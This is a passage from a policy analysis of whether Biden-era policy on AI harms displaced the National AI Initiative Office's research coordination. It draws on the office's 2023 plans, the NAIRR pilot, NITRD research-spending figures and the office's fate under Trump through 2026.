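The NAIIO lasted longer than Executive Order 14110, but it could have been weakened while Biden's other AI policies were in force. "Displacement" could mean that the office produced less research policy, that the government spent less on AI research, or that the office lost standing in the White House. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a neglected office can still publish a good plan, and research budgets can grow while senior officials ignore the people who coordinate them.

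The charge of displacement is mostly an inference from events, since the order's best-known critics in Congress made different complaints. In March 2024, Nancy Mace's House subcommittee held a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI", where Republicans objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. The party's platform that year promised to repeal the order because it "hinders AI Innovation". These critics thought Biden was slowing down companies, not neglecting a research office. Lucas and Comer's 2023 letter about the Blueprint came closer to the charge, but they were defending NIST's framework rather than the NAIIO.

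### What the office produced

In October 2022, OSTP had just published the Blueprint and the NAIIO had no director. The next eight months were the office's most productive for research policy. If rights policy had crowded out research, the effect should have been visible during that period.

In January 2023, the task force that Tess deBlanc-Knowles co-chaired finished its plan for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a system of shared computing power, data and tools. In March, OSTP published the country's first strategy on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let researchers learn from sensitive data without exposing the people it describes. NSF credits deBlanc-Knowles with leading that work. In May, the White House released the new national AI research plan, which she had overseen.

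The 2023 plan kept all eight strategies from the first Trump administration's 2019 version. These cover long-term research, collaboration between people and AI, ethical and social effects, safety and security, shared data, standards, the workforce, and partnerships with industry. The 2023 plan added a ninth, on international collaboration. It also reworded the first strategy, which had called for long-term investments in "AI research", to specify "fundamental and responsible AI research".

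This was a modest change of emphasis. The research program already covered ethics and safety when Biden took office, because the Obama administration's 2016 plan included strategies on both and Trump's officials kept them.

The plan missed the 2020 Act's deadline of 1 January 2023 by nearly five months. A director or a few more staff might have finished it sooner, but there is no sign that the Blueprint caused the delay.

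The case for displacement is a little stronger for the period after Biden signed the executive order. DeBlanc-Knowles, who was behind most of the NAIIO's known research work, left the office at about that time. On 12 December 2023 she became special assistant for AI to NSF's director, leading the agency's work on the order.

She remained in government, though. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) lists her as a co-chair of the interagency subcommittee on machine learning and AI. Two of the other co-chairs, Diane Staheli and Travis Hoppe, represented the NAIIO. The subcommittee had also helped publish a progress report on trustworthy AI research from 2020 to 2024.

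The NAIIO produced nothing as substantial as the 2023 plan in the rest of Biden's term, but the law did not require another plan until 2026.

### The shared computing resource

NAIRR is the best test of whether policy on AI's harms displaced the office's research work, because it began as a research project under the 2020 Act and later became an assignment in Biden's order on AI's risks.

The task force wanted to help researchers who could not afford the computing power that modern AI requires. Under its plan, university researchers would use a central portal to apply for time on government supercomputers or commercial cloud services and to get data and training. The task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years and recommended that NSF host the system.

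Biden could not provide $2.6 billion without Congress, so he told NSF to launch a pilot within 90 days, by 28 January 2024. NSF launched it on 24 January with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. The first 35 projects received resources that May, and by October the pilot had supported more than 150 research teams, according to the White House.

The pilot depended heavily on donations. Nvidia alone pledged $30 million in computing and software, but that was only a little over 1% of what the task force estimated the full system would cost.

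The order therefore helped this research project by giving it a deadline and the President's backing. It did less for the NAIIO, because NSF ran the pilot. But the task force had chosen NSF, and the NAIIO was far too small to run a national computing service.

The pilot also continued under President Trump. His July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended building on it, and NSF then announced an operations center for a lasting version, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

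### Whether research money fell

The federal computing and networking program, NITRD, totals what agencies spend on AI research. It separates "core" AI research, such as work on machine learning, from AI work within other programs, such as robotics.

The figures below cover core research and include supplemental funds. The 2023 figure comes from the November 2024 supplement, and the others come from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026).

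| Fiscal year | Core AI research | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.99 billion | Actual |
| 2024 | $2.24 billion | Actual |
| 2025 | $2.36 billion | Estimate |
| 2026 | $1.83 billion | Trump's request |

Core AI research thus grew by about 12% in fiscal year 2024, which began four weeks before Biden signed the order.

The November 2024 budget supplement, published near the end of Biden's term, put core research at only $1.81 billion for fiscal year 2024. It put all AI research at $3.01 billion, down from $3.21 billion the year before. Anyone who suspected that policy on AI's harms had displaced research could have cited that drop.

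The 2026 supplement raised the core figure for 2024 by more than $400 million, with the largest increases at NSF and the Department of Energy. Some of the increase may come from relabeling, because Energy's figures for two other kinds of computing research also changed by hundreds of millions of dollars, in opposite directions. The 12% growth is therefore uncertain, but there is no good evidence of a fall.

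Trends before 2023 are harder to measure. GovWin's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2022) reported a request of $1.8 billion for fiscal year 2023, nearly 6% more than the request for 2022. But Federal Budget IQ pointed out that that year's supplement, which also covered 2021 and 2022, was the first to include all unclassified Defense Department programs. An apparent increase from older reports could therefore reflect more complete counting rather than growth.

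Biden still sought more money for AI research after the executive order. His request for fiscal year 2024 had included a 19.2% increase, according to NITRD, and in 2024 he asked for 6.5% more than in that request.

Congress was less generous and did not fund even the amounts it had authorized. The 2020 Act authorized $957 million for AI research and education at NSF in fiscal year 2023 and just over $1 billion in 2024. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress must still appropriate the money. NSF's AI research budget was about $798 million in 2023. The first count for 2024 was $603 million. A later revision to NSF's core research raised that to roughly $750 million, still about a quarter below the authorized amount. The categories do not match exactly, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

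Funding did fall for one program that the 2020 Act authorized, the National AI Research Institutes, which are centers based mostly at universities. It went from $118.5 million in 2023 to $69 million in 2024. The Department of Agriculture accounted for nearly two-thirds of the drop, which may partly reflect the timing of multi-year grants.

Policy on AI's harms could also have changed what research money was spent on. Biden's 2025 budget request would have raised core AI research by a net $165.5 million over the level Congress enacted for 2024. NIST and the National Nuclear Security Administration together accounted for $73.5 million of that. The nuclear agency wanted its share mainly for computing to test AI systems for dangers such as threats to critical infrastructure. NIST's increase was for an AI initiative that probably included the new AI Safety Institute.

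This is the best budget evidence for displacement, but it is limited. NSF's core AI research would have grown by more than NIST's and the nuclear agency's combined. NIST also never got most of its increase. It received an estimated $47 million for core AI research in 2025, instead of the $85 million Biden requested. Safety research was also part of the mission Congress set in the 2020 Act.

In July 2024, OSTP director Arati Prabhakar said in Brookings' *The State of US AI Innovation and Readiness* that the administration's task was to manage AI's risks so that the country could seize its benefits. She said the government spent about $3 billion to $4 billion a year on AI research, which she called "pretty modest" and attributed partly to budget caps. She supported a proposal to raise the total to $32 billion.

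Prabhakar thus acknowledged that work on risks had moved faster than investment in research. This does not show that the work on risks displaced research, because a president can issue an executive order on risks without Congress, which would have to approve a tenfold increase in research spending.

After rescinding the order, Trump requested $2.8 billion for AI research in fiscal year 2026, about 16% less than Biden's last request. This is a rough test of whether policy on AI's harms had held research money down, because if it had, the request should have risen. AI's share of the total computing research request did rise, from 30% to 36%. Congress then gave the five main research agencies more than Trump had asked for, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*.

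### Whether the office lost standing

The strongest evidence that the NAIIO was eclipsed is that it went without a director for months and that Biden's order then gave much of its announced role as "central hub" to the White House AI Council. Prabhakar told Brookings that she had spent much of her time on AI since ChatGPT appeared, so AI had plainly become more important to OSTP even though the NAIIO had not.

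One reply is that the NAIIO had little standing to lose. It had no budget and few staff well before the order, and the government was already bad at carrying out its AI policies. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), the Stanford researchers Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho examined the requirements that two Trump-era executive orders and the AI in Government Act had imposed on agencies. They could publicly verify compliance with fewer than 40% of them. For example, 88% of the agencies they examined had not published required plans on their authority to regulate AI.

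The study shows that, before frontier safety policy took over the White House's agenda, having a "central hub" had not made agencies do what the law and the President required. Most of those duties did not belong to the NAIIO, so the study is not an assessment of the office.

Another reply is that research and policy on harms were never separate missions. *White House A.I. director says U.S. should model Europe's approach to regulation* (Reilly, 2021), published in *Fortune*, covers a November 2021 conference where Lynne Parker described the national AI initiative's goals. She put research first, then American leadership in trustworthy AI, then education for AI-related jobs. She also said the right regulation could "actually spur innovation" because people will not use technology they distrust, and she called the European Union's proposed AI Act a good approach for the United States to consider.

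Parker had been the office's director under Trump, so this was not simply the view of a Biden appointee. She gave privacy-enhancing technologies as a practical example. She argued that China had the advantage of massive amounts of data, but that democracies could compete better if they learned to share data while protecting people's privacy. This work combined research with privacy policy, and deBlanc-Knowles later led the strategy for it from the NAIIO.

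Parker is persuasive about the subject matter but does not address the concern about staff time. Three people cannot coordinate research, support an advisory committee and help with an executive order at once, however well the goals fit together. Nobody has published how the NAIIO's staff divided their hours, so it is unclear how much the research work suffered.

The order also supported research. Its principles call for investment in AI research and education. Besides the NAIRR pilot, Biden told NSF to fund at least four new AI research institutes and the Department of Energy to start a program to train 500 more scientists by 2025. He gave these instructions directly to the agencies that had the money, which was sensible but left the NAIIO with less to coordinate.

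The NAIIO probably became less important relative to the rest of the White House's AI work. But "displaced" is too strong, because the office had never held the influence that Reed's council later had.

### The office after January 2025

The research initiative that the 2020 Act created will end on 1 January 2031, ten years after the Act took effect, unless Congress extends it.

Parker returned to OSTP in January 2025 as its principal deputy director, a more senior job than she had held at the NAIIO. According to MeriTalk, she said she had come back to help the office "hit the ground running" under Trump, and she left in August to return to retirement.

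It is unclear whether the NAIIO now has a director or any staff. The November 2024 budget supplement had the office's name in its title and listed Karen Kornbluh as director. The May 2026 edition is still the annual report that the 2020 Act requires, but its title omits the office and it lists no director. The House Science Committee's background paper for a January 2026 hearing credits OSTP with coordinating the initiative and does not list the NAIIO among the relevant bodies. The office may exist only in law, with other OSTP staff doing its work.

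In October 2026 the White House gave a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026).

The House Science Committee held its January hearing partly to prepare for reauthorizing the 2020 Act. It has since advanced narrower bills. On 25 June 2026 the committee voted 29–0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had introduced a week earlier. The bill would amend the 2020 Act to give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that Biden's administration had set up as the AI Safety Institute. Roll Call (2026) reported that the committee put off decisions about the center's funding, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to authorize $100 million.

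By the same margin, the committee approved the CREATE AI Act, which would establish NAIRR permanently. Both bills went to the full House. If they pass, Congress will have strengthened both AI testing and shared computing for researchers, and added the testing center to the law that created the NAIIO. The committee's summaries of the two bills do not mention the NAIIO.
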